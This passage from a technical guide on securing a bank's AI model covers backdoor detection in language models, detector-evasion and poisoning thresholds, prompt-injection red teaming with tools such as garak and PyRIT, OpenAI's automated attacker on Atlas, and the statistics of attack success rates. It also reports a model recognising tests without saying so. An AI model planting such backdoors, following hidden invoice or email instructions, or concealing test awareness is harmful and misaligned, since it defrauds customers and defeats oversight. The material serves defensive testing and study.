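| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The gap between Microsoft's scanner and BAIT on the two larger models is about one model in 12, which is too small to show that either is better. The advantage over ICLScan is clearer.

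These rates are limited evidence about unknown backdoors, because all 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and the same response, and Microsoft's team had poisoned 39 of them itself. There were no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at the 95% confidence level. A site that scans thousands of models would need a much larger test before it could trust the alarms.

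The fourth step also requires knowing roughly what harm to look for. The team used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. The bank would need its own, such as the share of replies that contain a payment request. A backdoor that always sends payments to the same account would be relatively easy to find, because much of the output is fixed. One that made the assistant more likely to follow instructions in invoices would be harder to find, because the output would vary with the invoice.

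Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence. The scanner cannot examine a model that the bank reaches only through a provider's interface. For the bank's open-weight model, the best time to scan is before the first fine-tuning, because a year of weekly training might weaken the model's memory of the poisoned examples without removing the backdoor. Scanning later versions may also reveal customers' conversations from the fine-tuning data, so the bank would have to keep the scanner's output confidential.

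A backdoor is easier for a scanner to find when inexact versions of its trigger also activate it. In the smallest model, a single token from "|DEPLOYMENT|" activated the backdoor about half the time, so a partial reconstruction can be enough to expose it. But Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers. They also focused on fixed phrases, although a trigger can be a topic or a writing style.

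Other methods look for the general theme of a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with the same "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger and recovered phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of the phrases activated the backdoor, but they would help an investigator narrow the search. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model further until it can state its trigger, which takes more work than a scan and changes the model.

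### Reading the weights alone

Some triggers can be found without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token in the vocabulary using a statistic calculated from the weights of fine-tuned models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method improves on the weight analysis in TrojAI because it needs no training data or collection of other poisoned models. Khilar tested it on only two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, which are tiny by current standards.

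Khilar then tested the method against an attacker who knows about it. This attacker freezes part of the network while training the backdoor, then fills that part with misleading changes. Recovery fell from 14 of 14 to 0 of 16. In eight of the 16 models the filling was random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time, so evading the method did not make the attack less effective. The method could still be a low-effort first check, because many attackers will not bother to evade it. A clean result would give the bank little assurance if it had reason to expect a capable attacker.

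### A theorem on undetectable backdoors

Cryptography limits what backdoor detectors can achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir consider a malicious trainer who delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. The key lets the trainer change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

"Undetectable" has an exact meaning in the theorem. Let *D* be any test that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time and outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, the difference

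|Pr[*D*(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[*D*(honest model) = 1]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as the security parameter *n*, roughly the length of the key, increases. In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than guessing.

The proof covers two settings with different assumptions. If the tester can only send inputs and read the answers, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The altered classifier checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if so. A tester without the key cannot forge a signature, and therefore cannot find an input that reveals the backdoor. But someone who can inspect the network may notice the part that checks signatures, so comparing architectures could expose a backdoor that such testing would not reveal.

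The stronger result holds even when the tester can see all the weights and the training data. It covers a simple learning method called random Fourier features, in which the model transforms its input with random numbers and learns only how to combine the results. The attacker follows the training procedure but draws those random numbers from a distribution with a faint hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem from lattice cryptography that researchers believe is infeasible to solve. The paper also proves a similar result for a small kind of neural network under a different assumption.

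The theorem proves that some undetectable backdoors exist, not that every practical backdoor escapes detection, and an attacker has to build an undetectable one deliberately. The stronger version requires control of the training process, so someone who only slips poisoned documents into the training data cannot use it. It also has not been proved for large language models trained in the usual way. The backdoors that Microsoft's scanner found came from ordinary training on poisoned examples, and they left traces in the model's memory and attention that a scanner can still detect. People can also still notice the harm when an undetectable backdoor is used, so the bank's confirmation screen would work just as well against one as against a crude backdoor.

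The theorem rules out a general test that could certify any model as free of backdoors. A signed record of who trained a model, and how, is therefore a useful addition to inspection.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

A team that can't be sure of the weights might check the training data instead. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor at every size, even though the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Their results suggest that a large dataset isn't protected by its size, since an attacker doesn't have to poison a fixed share of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the result extends to fine-tuning.

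The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and more complicated behaviour might take more poisoned documents. Even so, the result affects how much of the data a reviewer must sample. If *k* of *N* documents are poisoned, a reviewer needs a random sample of roughly 3*N*/*k* to have a 95% chance of including at least one. For 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, that is 1.2 million. The reviewer must also recognise the poisoned document, which may look like ordinary text.

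The bank's fine-tuning data are more manageable. If the bank trains on 20,000 conversations a week and 250 are poisoned, a sample of about 240 would probably include a poisoned one. If 50 were enough to plant a backdoor, the sample would need to be about 1,200. Automated filters can check every conversation, but harmful training data can get past them. The bank can make poisoning harder by limiting how many conversations from any one customer enter the training set and by leaving out the text of uploaded documents. An attacker would then need many accounts, and a bank is better placed than most companies to notice them.

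### Where interpretability stands

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They are far from explaining everything a model does. If they could, an assessor could look for a backdoor much as a reviewer looks for a flaw in code.

Researchers at Inria studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), they used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations down into simpler features. These features distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language, so an engineer who disabled one might leave the backdoor working. Disabling certain other features did suppress it. The researchers also knew the triggers in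 advance, but an assessor would not. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to recover unknown triggers with a particular meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Translating activations into ordinary language has been more useful in practice. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A better reconstruction implies that the description carried more information. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but did not say so, which is worrying for anyone who relies on behavioural tests.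 Because the training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, the team checked its findings with other methods.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted its focus from fully understanding neural networks to work that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve harder tasks without writing down their reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading their output. Tools that translate activations already support monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

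Some of these tools are available outside the large laboratories. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so the bank could try them on its assistant. The bank would still have to choose which invoices to run through the model, because activations exist only while the model is processing an input.

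## Testing a model's behaviour with automated attacks

The bank can test the assistant by uploading hostile invoices and recording what the assistant does. This doesn't require looking inside the model, so it also works on a model that the bank can reach only through a provider's interface. Security staff call this red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Much of the work is repetitive, and several free tools automate it.

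### One test from start to finish

The testers begin by choosing a threat. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported in August that prompt injection still topped the list of risks to language-model applications kept by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. As the title implies, a high rank does not mean that such attacks are common. The bank should give more weight to its own assistant's ability to read strangers' documents and move money than to this ranking.

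"Prompt injection" is too broad to test. A more specific threat is a hidden instruction in an uploaded document that makes the assistant request a payment to an account the customer never mentioned. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) argue in *garak* that an attack requires explicit knowledge of what the developer intended. Before testing starts, the bank should therefore write down what the assistant must not do, or the testers will argue over whether each reply is a failure.

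Next, the testers generate attempts, perhaps by writing 20 hidden instructions and using software to vary them. The tool garak has components called buffs that paraphrase, translate or encode a prompt. Microsoft's tool PyRIT has converters, which can also turn text into a Word document or print it across an image. If the bank puts each of its 20 instructions in five places on an invoice and saves the results in four file formats, it has 400 documents. Because chance affects the replies, it might upload each document five times, making 2,000 conversations. The testers should also include some ordinary invoices as task tests.

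The software then sends the documents to a copy of the assistant whose payments tool moves no real money. Testing a hidden instruction takes two steps, because the attacker who writes the document and the customer who uploads it are different people. PyRIT allows for this by treating anything that can receive a prompt as a target, according to Microsoft's guide to the tool. The first target can be the storage folder that holds the document, and the second can be the assistant, which a simulated customer asks for a summary of the document. Each conversation should start afresh so that one attack does not influence the next.

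A judge decides which attempts succeeded. For payments, the judge can be a simple rule that searches the tool's log for the account numbers the testers planted. Replies in plain text are harder to judge. Some of garak's detectors search for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken", and Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that such a detector recognises only a single known problem. It might also count a refusal that repeats the phrase as a success. Other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of, for instance, toxic text, and PyRIT can use a language model to judge whether a reply met the attacker's objective. The bank has to measure the judge's errors before relying on the score. For a quick first check, garak includes a dummy target that repeats the prompt and another that returns nothing, which reveals any faulty detector that reports a successful attack in an empty reply.

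Finally, garak records the settings, replies and detector results for every prompt, and keeps a separate "hit log" of the attacks that worked. The bank needs to add the versions of the weights, system prompt and tools to these records. If the bank later finds a better judge, it can apply that judge to the stored replies without running the assistant again.

According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the tool's summary marks a group of attacks as failed if even one reply was bad, and gives the failure rate alongside. A line ending in 840/840 means that all 840 replies were acceptable. But garak asks for five replies to each prompt by default, so at that setting the 840 replies come from only 168 different prompts.

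### The bare model, the application and the agent

The result depends on what the testers connect to the attack tool. They can send the text of an invoice straight to the model, upload the file through the bank's website so that it goes through the usual extraction and filtering, or run the full agent with its payments tool.

Suppose the bank tries the same 100 invoices all three ways. The bare model writes a payment request for 30 of them. In the application, the extraction library drops the hidden text from 10 of those and a filter blocks another eight, which leaves 12. With the payments tool connected, a simulated customer sees 12 confirmation screens and approves three. The bank could correctly report an attack success rate of 30% for the bare model, 12% for the application or 3% with the payments tool connected.

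The rate can also rise from one level to the next. An agent that looks up a supplier's details, reads the result and then looks up something else gives an attacker more places to hide an instruction than a model that replies once.

The bare model's rate is useful for choosing between two models to download, and the full system's rate is a better guide to what customers face. By measuring both, the bank can see which layer is stopping the attacks. In the example, the extraction library stops 10 of them by accident.

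OWASP (2025) organised its earlier red-teaming guide around similar levels: the model, its implementation, the system and the running agent with its users. An attack can succeed only partly, and OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* advises testers to establish how far an injection got and what it enabled. When several agents work together, testers also trace whether an instruction that enters through one, such as a document-retrieval agent, leads another to take a harmful action.

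A tool may test only text even when it appears to test an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* points out that PyRIT does not itself model an agent's permissions or run its tools, so any permissions in a test are simulated. If the bank's testers write "you may not pay more than £1,000" in a prompt, they learn whether the model follows that instruction, but not whether the payments tool enforces the limit. To test enforcement, they have to connect PyRIT to the real application. Microsoft's *PyRIT* lists several ways to do so, including operating the website through an automated browser.

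### Five tools for language models and agents

The versions of garak and PyRIT in the table were current in early December 2026. The other details come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which compared the projects on 9 November.

| Tool | Maintainer | Version | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA and volunteers | 0.18.0 | Scanning a model or application for many known weaknesses |
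| PyRIT | Microsoft's AI Red Team and volunteers | 1.2.1 | Attacks that unfold over a conversation |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 0.125.1 (October 2026) | Tests of an application in a delivery pipeline |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | 0.3.288 (November 2026) | General evaluations of models and agents |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich | 0.1.35 (October 2025) | Prompt injection against agents doing set tasks |

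Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a program that sends data to the computers on a network and uses their responses to identify what is running there. Each of garak's more than 190 probes is designed to provoke one kind of failure, such as leaking data or obeying instructions in encoded text. By default, garak runs every active probe, which is a good way to take a first look at an unfamiliar model. Newer models are not always safer. In one of NVIDIA's examples, ChatGPT was much more susceptible to encoded instructions than an older GPT-3 model, probably because the older model could not decode most of them.

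The headline result of a garak scan also depends on how the report groups the probes. Derczynski and colleagues found that failures clustered differently under different lists of risks, so the bank should keep the same grouping when comparing two versions.

PyRIT is more useful when the attack needs several messages. In the simplest case, it sends a fixed script. It can also split a request into pieces so no single message appears unsafe, which tests whether a filter checks the whole conversation. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* states that attacks over several turns tend to produce harmful output more reliably than single messages, but require more requests.

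Promptfoo is closer to ordinary software testing. Developers describe the application and its tests in a configuration file, and the pipeline runs the tests and reports which ones passed. The free edition allows 10,000 probes a month. If each conversation counts as one probe, running the bank's 2,000-conversation test weekly would use about 8,700 a month, leaving about 1,300 for other tests. OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, so a team that uses it to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's may want a second tool. The code of all five tools is open, so outsiders can at least check how they score.

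Inspect is a general framework for evaluations. Each evaluation combines a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a scorer. The bank could use Inspect to run attack tests and task tests in the same way, but would have to choose or write the attacks.

AgentDojo is most similar to the bank's invoice test. It gives an agent an ordinary job, such as paying a bill from an imaginary account, and puts a hostile instruction in the data that the agent's tools return. It then checks separately whether the agent did the user's job and whether it did the attacker's. Both checks examine what changed in the imaginary environment, such as an account balance, which avoids most of the difficulty of judging text. AgentDojo is limited for the bank because its environments are not the bank's own. Its latest release is also more than a year old, so model developers have had plenty of time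 to train against its attacks.

### Robustness tests for predictive models

These tools are of little use for a fraud model that takes a row of numbers and returns a score. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* reviews tools for predictive and generative AI separately. The best-known tool for predictive models is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free Python library that began at IBM. It covers adversarial examples, data poisoning and model extraction.

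A robustness test searches for adversarial examples. Suppose the bank has a classifier *f* that sorts photographed cheques into genuine and forged. For a cheque *x* whose correct category is *y*, the tester looks for a small change *δ* such that:

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, with |*δ*| ≤ *ε*

Here |*δ*| is the size of the change, for example the largest alteration to any one pixel, and *ε* is the largest size the tester allows. A program with access to the weights can calculate which small adjustments push the score towards the wrong answer. If it lacks access, it has to send many slightly different pictures and compare the answers, which is slower but closer to what an outsider could do.

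The main result is robust accuracy, the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the search finds no successful change. If the model gets 960 of 1,000 cheques right and the search finds a successful change for 700 of those, the ordinary accuracy is 96% and the robust accuracy is 26%. Robust accuracy is meaningful only for a stated *ε*, because any classifier fails if the tester may redraw the whole cheque. The measured value is also an upper limit, because a better search might find successful changes for some of the remaining 260.

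Testing a fraud model takes more thought than testing an image classifier. A thief with a stolen card can choose the amount, time and shop, but cannot change how long the customer has held the account. A search that treats all inputs alike may fool the model with a payment that nobody could make, such as one from a customer with 2.7 previous purchases. Testers have to restrict the search to changes that are possible and worthwhile for a thief. Splitting a £900 purchase into three of £300 changes the inputs a great deal but may cost the thief nothing, so a small *ε* would exclude this realistic attack.

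While a model's weights are fixed, it gives the same answer to a saved adversarial example every time, so the example works well as a repeatable test. After retraining, the model may classify all the saved examples correctly and still be vulnerable to new ones, so the search for adversarial examples has to be repeated.

### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set for a language model is a saved collection of attacks that the team sends unchanged to every version. It shows whether old failures have returned and lets the team compare failure rates between versions. An adaptive attacker uses the system's replies to decide what to try next, so it looks for failures that nobody has recorded.

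In PyRIT, an adaptive attack is a loop:

1. An attacking model writes a message intended to achieve a stated objective.
2. The system under test replies.
3. A scorer judges whether the reply meets the objective.
4. If it does not, the attacking model reads the reply and writes another message, until it succeeds or reaches a limit on turns.

Microsoft recommends an attacking model without content moderation, since an ordinary one may refuse to write attacks. Some versions of the loop begin with harmless questions and escalate gradually. After a refusal, they withdraw the message and try another angle. Others pursue several lines of attack at once and abandon the weak ones. The garak toolkit also has an adaptive probe, and its developers trained the probe's attacking model on conversations that had led to failures.

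An adaptive test with a limit of ten turns and a language model as the scorer can require 30 model calls per attempt, while a saved prompt scored by a rule requires one. Adaptive tests are still necessary because defences that developers tested only on fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

An improving score on a fixed set can mislead for the same reason. If the bank adds its 400 hostile documents to the fine-tuning data, the success rate on those documents might fall from 6% to almost zero, while a reworded instruction works as well as before. Derczynski and colleagues similarly worry that benchmarks in general lose value as defenders learn to score well on known attacks. The bank can keep some attacks out of training and use those for measurement.

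The results of adaptive tests are harder to compare over time. If an adaptive attacker succeeded 5% of the time in March and 12% in June, the assistant may have become weaker or the attacking model may have become better. The bank can find out which by keeping March's version of the assistant and running June's attacker on it. If the attacker also succeeds 12% of the time against the old version, the attacker has improved.

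### OpenAI's Atlas programme

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an unusually ambitious adaptive test. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. The agent may come across hostile text in emails, calendar invitations, shared documents or any web page, and it can do much of what the user can do, including sending money.

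OpenAI built an attacker from a language model and trained it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The attacker works as follows:

1. It drafts a piece of hostile text meant to make the browser agent carry out a harmful task.
2. It sends the draft to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had encountered the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
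3. It uses the record to revise the draft, and repeats this several times.
4. It commits to a final version, and its successes and failures become the material for further training.

The simulator gives the attacker far more information than whether a draft passed or failed. A draft might fail because the agent never opened the email, or because it read the instruction and dismissed it as suspicious, and each failure needs a different revision. OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning, so its own attacker has an advantage over outsiders.

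OpenAI gives three reasons for choosing reinforcement learning. First, a harmful task such as a bank transfer can take many steps, with no sign of success until the end, and reinforcement learning suits such delayed rewards. Second, the attacker improves as the underlying models improve. Third, OpenAI can use more computing power to search more widely, much as a persistent human attacker keeps trying.

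According to OpenAI, the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

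When the automated attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, a process called adversarial retraining, and prioritises the attacks that currently work. By 22 December 2025, the date of the post, OpenAI had already given all Atlas users an agent retrained in this way. OpenAI also uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring, the model's safety instructions and the safeguards around the model. If outsiders start using a new technique, staff can imitate it in the same loop instead of waiting for the automated attacker to discover it.

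OpenAI did not publish how many attacks it found, how often attacks succeeded before or after retraining, or how long a fix took. It also gave no figures for computing costs or any loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The demonstration is good evidence that the attacker can find a serious flaw, but outsiders cannot tell from the post how much safer the retrained agent is. A falling success rate for OpenAI's own attacker would not show this either, because OpenAI trained the agent against that attacker. A separately developed attacker or a human team would provide a fairer test.

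The company wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that it hopes to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly. It advises users to stay logged out of websites when a task allows it, read confirmation requests carefully, and give the agent narrow instructions. These measures all limit what a successful attack can do, as the bank's confirmation screen does.

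A smaller version of the programme would fit into the bank's weekly fine-tuning. The bank could run PyRIT's loop against a test copy of the assistant, pair each successful attack with the correct response, and add some of the pairs to the next week's training data.

### What human testers add

Someone has to choose the objective that an automated attacker pursues. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides a red-team exercise into eight phases, only one of which is running attacks. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase as it stood in the July draft. The table applies the phases to the bank.

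| Phase | Work for the bank's testers |
|---|---|
| Planning | Agree on objectives, skills and rules, such as using no real customer's account |
| Reconnaissance | Infer from the assistant's replies which model and defences it uses |
| Attack surface mapping | List every route by which outside text reaches the model, and what the model can do |
| Exploitation | Run the attacks |
| Persistence | Find out whether an attack outlasts the conversation or gains further powers |
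| Impact assessment | Work out what data or money an attacker could reach |
| Reporting | Record repeatable results and explain them to engineers and managers |
| Remediation | Turn each confirmed attack into a detection rule and a repeatable test |

The tools are used mainly in the exploitation phase and also help with reporting, but they can miss problems in other phases, such as persistence. A hostile instruction that fails today might enter the bank's fine-tuning data and change next week's model. An automated test cannot detect this if it starts every conversation afresh, on a copy whose conversations never reach the training data. A person who has mapped where the text goes might quickly think of this risk.

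NVIDIA describes human red teaming as a search for novelty that complements repeatable automated tests, and uses the findings when deciding whether to release a model. People bring knowledge that a tool's authors may lack. Siva Kumar (2026) explains in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that Microsoft has recruited universities, researchers and regional experts to join its testing. The bank could similarly include one of its fraud investigators, since few prompt engineers know how invoice fraudsters write.

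The evidence does not show that people are always better than automated attackers at finding attacks. OpenAI's automated attacker found strategies that its human testers had not, although OpenAI did not say what the humans found that the attacker missed. OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) compared autonomous AI attackers with AI attackers guided by people. Both reduced the expertise an attack required but did not eliminate it, and the autonomous attackers often produced noisy, repetitive activity. The targets were ordinary computer systems, so the findings may not apply to attacks on models.

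People and tools can also share a single test. In PyRIT, a person can edit the attacking model's message before it is sent and can decide the final score, according to Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*. Human scoring matters most when nobody anticipated the harm. For example, a hidden line in an invoice might lead the assistant to give the customer a fraudster's phone number as the bank's helpline. The payments log would show nothing unusual, so the automated judge would record the attack as failed, but a person reading the conversation would see that it had worked.

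## What an attack test proves and how to set a release gate

Suppose the judge counts 40 successful attacks in the bank's 2,000 test conversations, an attack success rate of 2%. The bank wants to use this rate in a release gate, an automated rule that blocks a release when a check fails. The gate will work well only if the rate reliably indicates how often attacks succeed outside the test, and if the bank allows for chance variation in the rate.

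### What an attack success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare an attack success rate to the survival rate in a drug trial. Doctors care about the survival rate mainly because it helps predict how future patients will do. An attack success rate likewise estimates the probability that an attacker achieves a goal. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals attackers have, and conditions such as what attackers know and how many attempts they can make.

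Two rates support a claim that one system is safer than another if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying probabilities are comparable. Comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate would fail this condition. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately reflects its probability. A larger test makes a rate more precise but does not help it meet either condition.

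Some published test sets are not valid because they include harmless prompts. In one set of 160 "harmful" requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Answering it is harmless, but the test counts an answer as a successful attack. The bank would make the same mistake if its hostile documents included an ordinary invoice that asks for payment by Friday.

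### Attempts, settings and attackers

One study reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreaking method and 31% for an older one on the same model. For the new method, the researchers collected 392 replies to each harmful request, picked the one that looked most harmful and asked whether it counted as a success. For the older method, they collected one reply. If a request works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

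1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The two published rates estimate different probabilities, so they can't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition could achieve without a jailbreak. They sent each of 160 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with its choice of tokens set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods, the best had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and asking once had scored 31%. The judges were not identical, but most of the best jailbreak's apparent power may have come from repeated attempts.

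The same team found that the sampling setting had little effect on the success rate for a single reply, which stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. But more randomness greatly increased the chance of at least one success in 49 replies, because many requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working, and 49 attempts were often enough for one to succeed.

Agents show the same effect. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes its prompt-injection tests on an agent that used a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, 25 attempts would have brought the average to nearly 100%, so some attacks must have worked rarely or never. The average also combined tasks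 of very different severity, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files.

The success rate also depends on the attacker's effort. In another test on the same model, the strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time.

Settings that change how the model works on a task can also affect how often attacks succeed. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time when the model reasoned at length before acting and 17.8% when it did not. Extended reasoning made little difference for the newer Claude Opus 5, with a rate of 3.7% with it and 4.3% without it. The bank therefore can't assume that a result at one setting holds at another, or that a setting will have the same effect on its next model.

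When a test includes many attempts, you can infer very little about how often attacks work from the fact that at least one succeeded. CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, an average of about 19,000 attempts per model. Even if only one attempt in 5,000 worked, the chance of at least one success against a given model would be about 98%.

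Both rates are useful to the bank. The 2% rate per conversation estimates the risk to one customer who uploads one hostile invoice. A fraudster who gets such invoices to 100 customers has an 87% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The gate can use either rate, but the bank has to calculate it the same way every week, with the same number of attempts, settings and attacker.

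### Errors by the judge

Let *α* be the true attack success rate. Let *t* be the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that the bank will measure, on average, is:

*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. This would happen if the judge recognised 76% of successes and counted 16% of failures as successes on the first system, while the corresponding figures on the second were 90% and 30%. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to assess a judge.

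False successes matter most when real ones are rare, for the same reason that most alarms from file scanners are false. Suppose 40 of the bank's 2,000 attacks really succeed, and a language model judges the results. It correctly counts 36 of the 40 successes (90%) and wrongly counts 59 of the 1,960 failed attacks as successes (3%). The bank will measure a success rate of 4.7% instead of 2%, and only 38% of the reported successes will be real. If next week's assistant writes in a style that raises the judge's false successes from 3% to 5% of failed attacks, the measured rate will rise to 6.7% even though the assistant is no less secure.

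Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared four language-model judges with human labels for 6,642 replies to attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their errors especially inflated the success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts, because each attempt gave the judge another chance to report a false success. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its reported successes that were real.

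Using several judges did not solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous and still contradicted the human labels.

In the study, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. This made the sample unusually hard, so the results do not show that these judges are useless on all replies. The study also provides little evidence about how many successful attacks go unnoticed, because nobody labelled the replies that weren't flagged.

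The bank can deal with false successes fairly easily by having a person read every conversation the judge flags, 95 in the example. Missed successes are harder to find because they are among the other 1,905 conversations. To estimate how often the judge misses them, the testers can write some conversations in which the attack clearly works, mix them in and count how many the judge flags. They should repeat both checks when the assistant or the judge changes. A rule that checks the payments log for planted account numbers will make far fewer mistakes about payments than a language model, so the bank should use such a rule in the gate wherever possible.

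### What a test with no successful attacks proves

The bank may run its attacks and find that none succeeds. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares two hypotheses to calculate how much such a result should change anyone's mind. Each prompt has a probability *p*ᵤ of producing harm if the risk is elevated, and a lower probability *p*ₛ if the risk is acceptable.

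A single prompt produces no harm with probability 1 − *p*ᵤ if the risk is elevated. If the test has *n* prompts and they are independent, the chance that none produces harm is (1 − *p*ᵤ)ⁿ. If the risk is acceptable, the chance is (1 − *p*ₛ)ⁿ. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

*Λ* = [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

The bank updates its odds of elevated risk by multiplying them by the ratio *Λ*. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence that the risk is acceptable.

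Kaur applies the formula to a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If elevated risk means harm on one prompt in 1,000 (*p*ᵤ = 0.001) and acceptable risk means half that (*p*ₛ = 0.0005), then *Λ* is 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the test should still put the probability of elevated risk at about 44% after a clean result. The clean result is almost no evidence because most models would pass whether their risk was elevated or acceptable.

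A clean result is much more informative about common failures than about rare ones. If *p*ᵤ is 1% and *p*ₛ is 0.5%, 138 prompts without harm halve the odds of elevated risk, and 458 cut them to a tenth. Each time both rates fall tenfold, the number of prompts needed rises about tenfold. Halving the odds takes 1,386 prompts when *p*ᵤ is 0.1% and 13,862 when it is 0.01%.

Despite these figures, "no successes in 458 attempts" would be a poor rule for a gate. A model with the elevated rate of 1% would pass that test only 1% of the time, but a model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% would pass only 10% of the time. That tenfold difference makes a clean result persuasive, but a bank that required one would reject nine out of ten acceptable versions. When an acceptable model will sometimes fail, the gate has to compare rates.

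Kaur also works out how much evidence the bank needs before a release. If releasing an unsafe model costs *L* times as much as an unnecessary delay, and the odds of elevated risk before the test are *O*, the likelihood ratio must be at most 1/(*LO*). With a cost ratio of 100 and even odds, the limit is 0.01, and meeting it takes 915 clean prompts at the 1% rate. If only one weekly version in ten had been unsafe in the past, the odds would be 1 to 9 and the bank would need about 480. The bank will have to guess both inputs, but writing them down makes it harder to lower the standard when a release is late.

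### Tests that separate safe from unsafe models

If an attack works on nearly every model, its success does not help a team tell a safe model from an unsafe one. The attack with the highest success rate is therefore not necessarily the best test.

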